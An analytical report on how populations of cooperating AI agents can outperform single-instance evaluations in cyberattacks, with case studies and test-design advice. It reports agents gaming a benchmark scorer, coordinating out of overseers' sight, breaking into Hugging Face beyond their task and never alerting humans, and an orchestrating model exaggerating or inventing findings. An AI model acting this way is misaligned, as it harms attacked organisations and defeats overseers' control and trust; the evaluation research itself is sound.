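Someone trying to break into a computer network can usually learn quickly whether an idea is good, because an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or fails. Thousands of instances can therefore try different ideas without anyone having to judge them. Researchers in AI safety often have no such quick way to test their ideas.

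Intruders also tend to have many possible targets. A criminal group that wants money may not care which company it robs. If it attacks 30 companies and has a one-in-six chance with each, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − (5/6)³⁰, or 99.6 percent. The attacks don't depend on each other, so instances can carry them all out at once.

Work on a single target also divides well among instances. A company may run thousands of machines and programs, and an instance that finds nothing in one of them doesn't delay the other instances. Their results need little merging because an intruder may need only one way in, whereas the parts of a compiler all have to fit together.

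Once an instance finds a flaw or a working password, every other instance can use it with almost no extra work. A flaw in a widely used program may open every network that runs it. Defenders can also use many instances to search their own software, but they have to find and repair the flaws before an intruder finds one.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether instances find more software flaws when they cooperate. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and told them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also used its ordinary method, in which each agent searches an assigned section of code without communicating with the others.

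| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cooperating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 102,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

By this count, cooperation made each token about three times as productive. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, while the cooperating agents could look anywhere, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core. If we count only the flaws in the core but include all the group's tokens, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers this comparable to the independent agents' 310,000. That seems fair given one run of each method and a count as small as 21, although the comparison slightly understates the group's efficiency in the core, since the group used some of its tokens on other code.

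The two methods did about equally well in the same code because cooperation had little to improve. One agent's search didn't rely on another's, so a flaw that one agent missed didn't set back the others. The independent agents also had separate sections to search, so they avoided duplicating work without needing to communicate. The cooperating agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which probably helped, but they also used tokens on messages and reviews.

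The main advantage of the agents that shared a forum was their freedom to decide where to look. Anthropic didn't test independent agents that could search all the code, so some of this advantage might not require a forum. It expects specialization and coordination to outperform separate searches in the future. The model seems to have mattered more than the method, since a cooperating group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

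Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But the larger search missed only nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remained. The cooperating agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57 percent. If those 21 are a fair sample of the flaws in the core code, the group's 133 or so core findings are also 57 percent of the total, which would be about 230. The true total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one set of agents to find tend to be easy for the other. The group also found flaws at a steady rate until the end of its run, which is consistent with many remaining. More instances would probably have found more, at least for a while.

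The experiment measured only one part of an intrusion. An attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, reach a network that runs the software, and get from the first machine to something valuable. The counts also depend on an AI arbiter's judgement of what was valid.

### Espionage with people in charge

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case in which attackers used many instances for the whole process. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

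The attackers' software used Claude as an orchestrator that divided each operation into small tasks for subagents. The tasks looked legitimate when viewed separately, and the subagents didn't see the larger plan. Claude worked on several targets at once, with a separate context for each, and kept notes that let an operation resume days later or pass to another team. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, far more than a person could.

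People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the step from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person worked for two to ten minutes.

If a person spends ten minutes supervising every four hours of Claude's work, one operator could in principle handle 24 intrusions at once. A thousand would need about 42 operators. The attackers had automated most of the labour, but the number of people available to approve each step still limited how far they could expand.

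Claude also made the supervisors' work harder by often exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A harness can test a password by trying it, but deciding whether a document is valuable takes judgement. Intrusion suits many instances because success is easy to recognise, but this applies more to getting in than to choosing what to take.

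### How the Hugging Face intrusion began

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents broke into a company without anyone directing them. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to get the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents in a shared software repository.

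On the evening of July 8, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small share of the agents OpenAI had started, but a larger group than any in Anthropic's or Microsoft's experiments.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, which the company calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is not purely evidence about instances of one model. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in working with other agents, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. The investigators did not look into this.

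Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, so they spent the following days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't have one, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags. Over a thousand agents had made the same mistake, and discussing it for days did not correct it.

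### How the agents organized themselves

The agent that started the board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined, and the first agent sent it a file with everything it had learned. The second agent became the main coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned hundreds of jobs to particular agents.

While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. But the group had no single orchestrator. Other agents led their own projects, and many newcomers joined whichever project looked busy.

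The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do that. It announced a countdown, and when no one objected, it replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

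These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to hold off or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had posted 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. METR found at least one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

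Many of the agents recognized that their actions were outside their task. They sometimes restrained one another. For example, one agent proposed emailing a real person for access to some data, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Avalon-M1's groups similarly stopped reporting a simulated cyberattack during their training.

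### The attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The company hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents thought its private data might include records of earlier ExploitGym runs. The table lists the main events, with approximate times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 08:00 | The agent that started the board asks whether anyone has access to Hugging Face |
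| July 10, 09:40 | One agent finds working credentials and posts them |
| July 11, 04:40 | The same agent discovers how to read data from the company's servers |
| July 11, 06:00–12:00 | Hundreds of agents leave other projects to join the attack |
| July 11, 16:00 | Another agent gains deeper access, and the group begins to spread through the company's systems |
| July 12, 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
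| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

Individual agents made the discoveries at each stage, and many others joined afterwards. When the first agent found a way to read the company's data, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. That share then rose above 90 percent, and about 700 agents took part in total. They divided the work into what they called lanes, and a few agents acted as coordinators. By the morning of July 12, they had reached several private databases and code repositories.

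### What the group could do that one agent couldn't

METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Its clearest evidence comes from experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. A lone agent couldn't use the result of an experiment that ended its run, but in a group, the other agents can learn from it.

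The agents used this possibility deliberately. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left or no hope of a good score and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers ended their own runs. In one early case, an agent agreed to a test that might crash its system and never reported back. Within minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the test.

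This advantage goes beyond speed. An operator running attempts one after another could get the same effect only with a harness that passes the results of each failed attempt to the next. The agents had no such harness, so they had to rely on each other. The example is therefore good evidence that a group can do more than one isolated agent, but not that the instances had to run simultaneously.

The investigators say that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, and that they would need more experiments to judge how difficult the milestones were. During the period they studied, the group never achieved its main goal, a general way past the scorer. Some of the group's projects achieved little. For example, agents repeatedly tried to predict when their systems would restart and announced patterns that others soon disproved.

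The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These agents made errors, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The basic figures are more reliable because the investigators had the message board's contents and could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts.

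Nobody also ran the same agents on Hugging Face without a message board, so it is unknown whether a single agent would eventually have got in. One agent found both the credentials and the first way to read the company's data, which suggests that a capable agent might have made some progress alone. But it was looking for credentials because another agent had asked for them on the board.

### Noise, lost access and waiting

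A network under attack can change in response, unlike a mathematics problem or a benchmark program. Each failed attempt may alert someone, and the formula for repeated attempts leaves this out.

Suppose each attempt on a network has a 1 percent chance of getting in and a separate 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, after which the defenders lock the intruder out immediately. If the attempts come one after another, the chance that a success comes before an alarm is

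0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05),

or about 17 percent. A million further attempts wouldn't raise it. Without the alarm, a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

A population does better if the defenders are slow. If they take a full day to lock the intruder out after the first alarm, a lone instance that makes five attempts a day has about a 21 percent chance of success. A population that makes 200 attempts a day has at least an 87 percent chance, because it can make all 200 even if the first one sets off the alarm. The instances have to work at the same time here, since running them in sequence would give the defenders time to respond. But 200 attempts in a day are much easier to notice than five, so real defenders may react sooner.

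In both real cases, heavy activity attracted attention. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because of its sustained activity, and over the next ten days banned the accounts involved as it found them. At OpenAI, agents had been using an earlier message board in June. On July 4, they overloaded the software repository and it stopped working, which led to a security investigation.

Access that many instances share can also disappear for all of them at once. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the remaining agents all lost access at the same time. Some assumed at first that the service was just overloaded. An AI company can also cut off all of an attacker's instances by banning the attacker, unless the attacker has downloaded the model's weights.

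Cutting off communication between the agents worked only briefly. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages, and it restarted its experiments the next day. By the afternoon of July 8, new agents had found a way to communicate again. They had no memory of the earlier board, but they were in the same situation and had the same tendencies, so they came up with the same idea.

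Stopping the agents themselves may have had more effect. After many of them stopped on July 12, activity on the board fell sharply, and all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended their runs. The agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, so the attack might have faded anyway, and the drop in activity doesn't prove that a group collapses without its coordinators.

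An intrusion also has steps that must happen in order. Nobody could explore Hugging Face's internal systems before someone had found a way in. About 19 hours passed between the discovery of the credentials and the first access to server data, and another 11 before the group got deeper access. However, each of these steps was a search, and many instances can shorten a search by trying many ideas at once, as long as they don't all try the same one.

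### When one system is enough

By December 2026, a single instance of one of the best models could break into a fairly well-protected test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers reviewed it against likely threats and did not plant any route for an intruder to find.

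GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Twelve successes in twelve runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78 percent. A second attempt would therefore raise the chance of success to at least 95 percent, and a hundred more would add very little. In this case, running many instances mainly increases the number of networks that can be attacked at once. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that rate, one instance would need about 220 days to attack a thousand similar networks in turn, while a thousand instances could attack them all in just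 over five hours. Either way, the total cost would be about $50,000.

Real networks would be harder to break into than these figures suggest. In the test, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An active security team would hinder a large population of instances most, because its activity is hardest to hide. But defenders would also have to deal with many intrusions at once, and a company that uses the same software as a thousand others may have only hours to repair a flaw after the first attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

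With a weaker model, a group of instances might still break into a network where a single instance would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious candidate, since it failed every run on Zero Energy but took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. That intrusion doesn't show whether a group of GPT-5.6 Sol instances could succeed, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on another model. A direct test would be to give a large group of GPT-5.6 Sol instances the same network and a way to share what they find.

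## Why a test of one instance can understate what many can do

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't rule out that many instances of it could break into such a network. The same is true whenever a model scores zero on a test. On FrontierCyber, a test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39 percent on the Hard challenges, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved none of the Elite ones.

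Going from "one instance failed the test" to "the deployed population can't succeed" takes four assumptions.

| The inference assumes that | It can fail if |
|---|---|
| No success in the test means a success rate of practically zero | The rate is merely low, and the population makes far more attempts than the tester did |
| The test allowed enough tokens, attempts and feedback | Deployed instances get more |
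| Instances can't build on each other's partial results | They share findings or take over each other's work |
| Timing and access make no difference | The task has a deadline, needs several actions at once, or needs access that the test didn't provide |

### No successes in a hundred trials

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

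p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an instance fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a rate far below that could produce many successes across a large population of instances, and the test can't distinguish such a rate from zero.

| True success rate | Chance that 100 trials show no success | Chance that 1,000 independent attempts include a success |
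|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 1% |

Many tests run each task far fewer than a hundred times. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times per condition in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If all five runs fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still 45 percent. Epoch AI's test of GPT-5 on ten mathematics problems was unusually thorough. GPT-5 failed all hundred runs on each problem, but its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3 percent.

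Pooling failures from different tasks gives more trials, but it bounds only the average success rate across those tasks. If a model solves one task in half its attempts and never solves the other 99, trying each task once has a 50% chance of producing no successes.

Ruling out success by a population takes many more runs than the population itself makes. For a thousand attempts to have at most a 1 percent chance of any success, each attempt's chance has to be below about one in 100,000. A tester who only counts successes would need about 300,000 runs, all failures, to show this with 95 percent confidence. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, the attacker's thousand attempts would cost $10,000 and the test would cost $3 million.

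A tester can learn more from each trial by measuring probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model would nearly always refuse. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. For most of these forecasts, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model. This method is hard to apply to a long task, which an agent can complete in many different ways.

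### When progress survives a failure

Testers can also learn more from a few trials by dividing the task into steps. They set up each step as if the model had completed the earlier ones, then run the model from there.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published record in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten runs at each of four steps. At the paper's 97.5 percent confidence level, forty failures at the whole task would put the upper bound on the chance of success at about 9 percent. If an agent has to pass all four steps in a row, forty failures split evenly across the steps put its chance of completing the task below one in 16,000 at the same confidence level.

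That figure is for one pass through the task, and a persistent agent would make many. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent makes B attempts at single steps, its chance of finishing is roughly

B · p⁴ if every failure sends it back to the start, or

(Bp)⁴/24 if it keeps the steps it has completed.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts could be allowed, given the forty recorded failures, while keeping the chance of finishing the task at or below 1 percent. They got 169 attempts if failures erase progress (185 with a computer-assisted proof), but only 10 if progress is kept. The forty failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8 percent at every step. At that rate, a hundred attempts would finish the task about 0.5 percent of the time if failures erase progress, and 98 percent of the time if progress is kept.

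A population that shares its findings keeps much of its progress. Once an instance posts a working password, the others can start from the next step, and they still have the password if they fail there. Even the limit of ten attempts may be too high for such a group, because the calculation assumes that no attempt has a better chance than the tested instance had, regardless of earlier attempts. Notes on failed approaches could easily make that assumption false. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal, and that no hidden fact about the target makes all the steps succeed or fail together.

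### Scores that depend on the budget

More trials don't help if each one stops too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a practice network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens per trial, a thousand trials would probably all have failed, even with a model that can complete the task on a larger budget.

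Raising the budget on AISI's cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, according to OpenAI, and it was still rising at the highest budget. AISI expects performance would probably improve further beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

A score from a test with a fixed token budget is a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone with a larger budget can stop at the tester's limit and get the same result, so a larger budget can't reduce the best achievable score. If the score is still rising at the limit, more tokens will probably increase it. If it has leveled off, that shows only that more tokens don't help in that harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness summarized earlier work as the context filled up.

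The choice of token budget can change conclusions about risk. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI estimated that a leading model given 2.5 million tokens per task succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours. In AISI's earlier work with Irregular, about 8 percent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

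Other kinds of work benefit less. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath by 11.7 percentage points, though on only twelve problems. Going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

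Tests can also allow too few attempts or too little feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after their first. This raised scores by 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. An intruder testing an exploit gets this kind of feedback from each attempt.

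Developers have not always allowed for retries. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute lists 30 attempts per task for Anthropic's hacking challenges and 12 for OpenAI's, but often only one for OpenAI's tests of whether a model could improve AI systems. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

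### Running the instances in turn

A defender of single-instance tests can reply that these problems call for a more generous test, not a larger group. One set of chips can run a thousand instances in turn and do in a thousand days whatever they would do in a day running in parallel. The harness can run one instance for a minute, save its context, load the next, and deliver messages between them. The result should be the same if nothing outside the test changes in the meantime.

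*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one agent can simulate a group that follows a set workflow and uses a single model. The agent plays each member in turn, with the same instructions and the same view of the history, so it chooses each message from the same probability distribution as that member would. Because this holds at every step, the whole transcript has the same distribution too.

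The proof requires tools to always have the same effect for the same input. The choice of which member acts next must depend only on the visible history, and the two versions must either share their random choices or make none. In experiments that mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a single agent performed about as well as the group and cost less. Tran and Kiela's argument about lost information supports the same conclusion, if the single agent makes perfect use of its context.

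A single-instance test with the population's total token budget, good notes and a good checker could be strong evidence about the population, but only if the harness gives the instance fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total token limit, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7 to 60.6 percent.

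The long runs probably did worse because the models got stuck. When models received feedback on this exam, about nine in ten of the runs that never found the right answer ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting the same wrong one. Giving one session more time doesn't reproduce ten independent attempts.

A full test of this kind can also take too long. Work that ten thousand instances do in a day would take 27 years to reproduce on one set of chips. The tester could finish sooner by running many instances at once, but would then be testing a population.

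### What a sequence cannot reproduce

The argument for running instances in turn fails when their environment changes as they work. The proof requires a tool to respond to the same input in the same way each time, but in a changing environment it may respond differently an hour later. If a job takes one instance 100 hours and depends on a stolen password that expires in 24, that instance will fail even if the tester allows it a year. Five instances could finish in time if the job divides evenly and coordination takes little time.

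Some tasks require several things to happen at the same moment, such as opening a safe that needs two people to turn their keys together. Akl (2018), in *Unconventional Wisdom*, describes computations that succeed in parallel but not in sequence, and Nagy and Akl (2005) describe tasks at which a sequential machine fails altogether. In a network, many intrusions in the same hour could overwhelm a security team that could have handled them one at a time. A single instance can partly get around this limit by writing a program that acts in many places at once, but this works less well when each action needs a fresh decision, as in a hundred live conversations.

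A population of instances may also have more access than a single tested instance. A test usually gives an instance one isolated computer and one set of permissions, while deployed instances may work inside thousands of organizations, each with different files, accounts and usage limits. An instance with access to only one organization can't work through them all in turn. If a website allows five password guesses per account each day, a population with 1,000 accounts gets 5,000 guesses a day, but a test with one account measures only what five can achieve. A tester could give a single instance all 1,000 accounts, but few tests are set up this way.

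Finally, a group can sacrifice some of its members to gain information, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. In many single-instance tests, a crash or a blocked account ends the run and counts as a failure. Restarting the instance with notes on what it learned would help, but not if the failed attempt has locked the only account or alerted the defenders.

### When a single-instance result holds

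One instance's failure is good evidence that many instances would also fail if the task is mostly serial, the instance ran out of time, and the deployed instances won't have more time. If it failed through bad luck, one of a thousand parallel attempts may still succeed.

The result of testing one instance also tends to hold for many when nobody can recognize a success. A thousand instances may produce one correct design for a device and 999 faulty ones, but someone who can't tell them apart and can afford to build only one is hardly better off than with a single attempt. This no longer applies if it's easy to try all thousand. A fraudster, for example, can send a thousand messages without knowing which one will fool its recipient.

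A third case is a gap in knowledge that all the instances share, such as a fact or method the model never comes up with. A count of failures can't establish this, but the transcripts may help. If a hundred attempts all stop at the same step and none tries the method that works, that suggests a shared gap. If some attempts get much further than others, a low but real success rate is more likely. The tester can also supply the missing fact and see whether the model then succeeds. Even a shared gap may close if one deployed instance can look up the answer and tell the rest, so the test needs to allow the same access to information as the deployment.

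With a fixed total budget, one instance can do better than a group, as Kim and colleagues found on planning tasks. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved a smaller share of FrontierMath problems in ten short runs than in one long run with the same total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only when the total was at least 23 million tokens, probably because shorter runs ended before they made useful progress. But these results do little to support an inability argument, because an operator with enough chips can give each instance a full budget.

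## Designing tests for whole populations

The most reliable way to find out what a thousand cooperating instances can do is to run a thousand of them together. But the result is easy to misread, because a large group also uses far more tokens than one instance. Before the first run, testers should decide which claim they are testing, then choose the tasks, harness, group sizes and baselines, in that order.

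### From the claim to the group sizes

A claim such as "this model can't break into a well-protected network" leaves out how many instances will try, how long they have, what access they start with and whether they can communicate. A testable version might cover 1,000 instances with 10 million tokens each, a shared message board and 48 hours. It should specify what result would disprove it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to publish such conditions and to state whether they set them in advance.

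A test should include tasks that can be divided to different degrees. Mieczkowski and colleagues varied how many of 20 functions formed a chain. An intrusion test could similarly have one task of searching 50 separate programs for flaws and another of getting through ten machines in a fixed order. If extra instances help as much with the ten machines as with the 50 programs, the gain probably comes from repeated attempts rather than from dividing the work.

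The difficulty of a test also matters, because a team of instances can look like a waste of tokens if all the questions are easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of the model, compares a team of five instances with a single instance on the 1,266 web-search questions in BrowseComp. The team was typically about three times as fast on questions that earlier Claude models had answered correctly less than half the time, but no faster on questions they had always answered correctly.

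Results also depend on the harness. Anthropic tried an orchestrator that waits for its subagents, a team of equals with one member as lead, and a lead that keeps working while its subagents run. The waiting orchestrator scored 88.5 percent on BrowseComp, the team of five 85.4 percent and a single instance 84.3 percent. To find the most a population can do, a tester should try several harnesses and keep the best result.

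Groups and single instances should get the same instructions, except for any the group needs in order to communicate. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated before they could see any teammate's work. The difference from agents working alone came from one sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions, not from teamwork.

Group sizes should increase by a roughly constant factor, as in the tests of Agensh by Zhan and colleagues.

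### Three baselines

Each coordinated run of N instances needs three baselines.

| Baseline | Resources | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, same hours | As much time as the group, but far fewer tokens | What an operator gains by a deadline, from extra tokens and cooperation together |
| One instance, same total tokens | As many tokens as the whole group, over a much longer time | Whether many instances do better than one long effort |
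| N independent instances, best result taken | The same hours and total tokens as the group, but no contact | What cooperation adds to the extra tokens |

The comparison with N independent instances isolates coordination from extra compute. Let G be the group's score, S the score of one instance with the same hours, and I the best result of the N independent instances. Then

G − S = (I − S) + (G − I).

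I − S is the gain from extra attempts, and G − I is the gain from cooperation, which can be negative. *PACE* gives an example from a 2025 study of debate, though it uses a vote among five answers instead of the best result. A single run was right 67.0 percent of the time, a vote among five separate answers 74.7 percent, and a debate among five agents 71.5 percent. Debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single run, but 3.2 points less accurate than voting without discussion.

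The independent instances need a realistic way to choose their best result. If the tester picks it using hidden answers, the baseline is coverage, which an operator without those answers may be unable to reach. The group and the independent instances should have the same checker. For essays or research reports, which have no simple checker, another instance can read all N results and choose or combine them, as long as its tokens count towards the total.

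The token totals also have to match, and equal numbers of agents don't guarantee this. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying. *PACE* calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r at one half, that is 35 answers. A vote among five answers would therefore get only a seventh of the debate's tokens. Yang and colleagues matched the number of calls to the model, which still lets one side use more tokens if its calls are longer.

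Equal token limits aren't enough either, because instances may not use their full allowance. In Anthropic's BrowseComp test, the five-instance team had a total limit of 5 million tokens, and the single instance had 10 million. The team scored slightly higher in a fifth of the time. But Anthropic reports that groups used more tokens than single instances, so the lower limit doesn't show that the team used tokens more efficiently.

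When matching resources exactly isn't practical, *PACE* gives a rule for interpreting the comparison. A group has beaten a baseline fairly only if the baseline used at least as many resources. If the baseline used no more than the group and did at least as well, the group gained nothing from coordination. Any other result is inconclusive.

*PACE* applies this rule to 516 group configurations from nine studies. The group was ahead in 51, not ahead in 356, and undetermined in 109. Groups beat a single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the group was compared with several independent answers. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were already small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent methods, so these counts don't show how often coordination helps in general.

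A group can beat independent instances without learning anything from its messages. *PACE* describes an experiment in which five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each saw part of the evidence and had to choose among four candidates. Debate was right 18.2 percent of the time, while a vote among independent copies using nearly as many tokens was right 1.0 percent of the time. But when the experimenter replaced the debate messages with ones about other questions, accuracy rose to 24.8 percent, about the same as guessing. The evidence shared by all the copies favoured a wrong candidate, and irrelevant messages may have made the copies less likely to agree on it. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with replaced messages used 48 percent more tokens, but it still shows why a tester who wants to credit a gain to the content of messages should include a placebo of this kind.

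### What to measure

Success applies to the whole run, so a thousand instances that follow the same bad plan count as one failure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a common way of calculating confidence intervals makes them too narrow when there are few attempts and the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. A handful of failed runs can't rule out a substantial success rate, so testers should also record how far each run got.

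**Time to a set score** shows how much faster a group is than one instance. The tester should choose the score in advance, because the group's advantage can change during a run. On ProgramBench, a team of three Opus 4.8 instances reached a score of 60 percent about 1.8 times as fast as one instance, but the team and the single instance had about the same score by the end.

Busy servers can distort measurements of how long a group takes to finish a job. Anthropic therefore calculates each instance's time from the number of tokens it read and wrote, using a fixed speed for each, and adds the time the instance's tools took. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the slowest instance's total as the group's time. This works only if the total includes time spent waiting for other instances. If one instance works for ten minutes and another then continues for ten, the job takes 20 minutes,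 but the slowest instance's total would be only ten if waiting were left out.

**Tokens and cost per success** must include failed runs. If a group uses 500 million tokens per run and succeeds in two runs out of five, it uses 1.25 billion tokens per success, which costs $2,500 at $2 per million tokens. Anthropic's cost figures assume that instances can always reread earlier text at a reduced price, so the actual cost could be higher.

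**Duplicated work** is effort spent on something another instance has already done. In a search for software flaws, a simple way to measure it is to calculate the share of reports that repeat an earlier one. If instances submit 200 reports of 150 different flaws, 25 percent are duplicates. Deliberate checks of another instance's work shouldn't count as duplicates.

**The share of work merged** is the number of changes that reach the final product divided by the number proposed. A low share means the group wasted effort, but a high share doesn't mean the product is good, as Anthropic's game-building groups showed.

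### How far to extend the curve

Testers who can't afford to test a whole population may underestimate its capability if they extrapolate from small groups. In the Agensh results, going from one instance to eight raised the average score across five programs from 19.31 to 20.68 percent, or about 0.46 points per doubling. At that rate, 128 instances would have scored 22.5 percent, but they scored 28.78 percent.

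On pandoc, the estimate was too high instead. Extrapolating from the average gain per doubling between 1 and 128 instances gave 58.2 percent for 1,024 instances, but the actual score was 55.06 percent. An error of three points may be acceptable for planning a software project, but it matters more when the score is the chance of causing serious harm.

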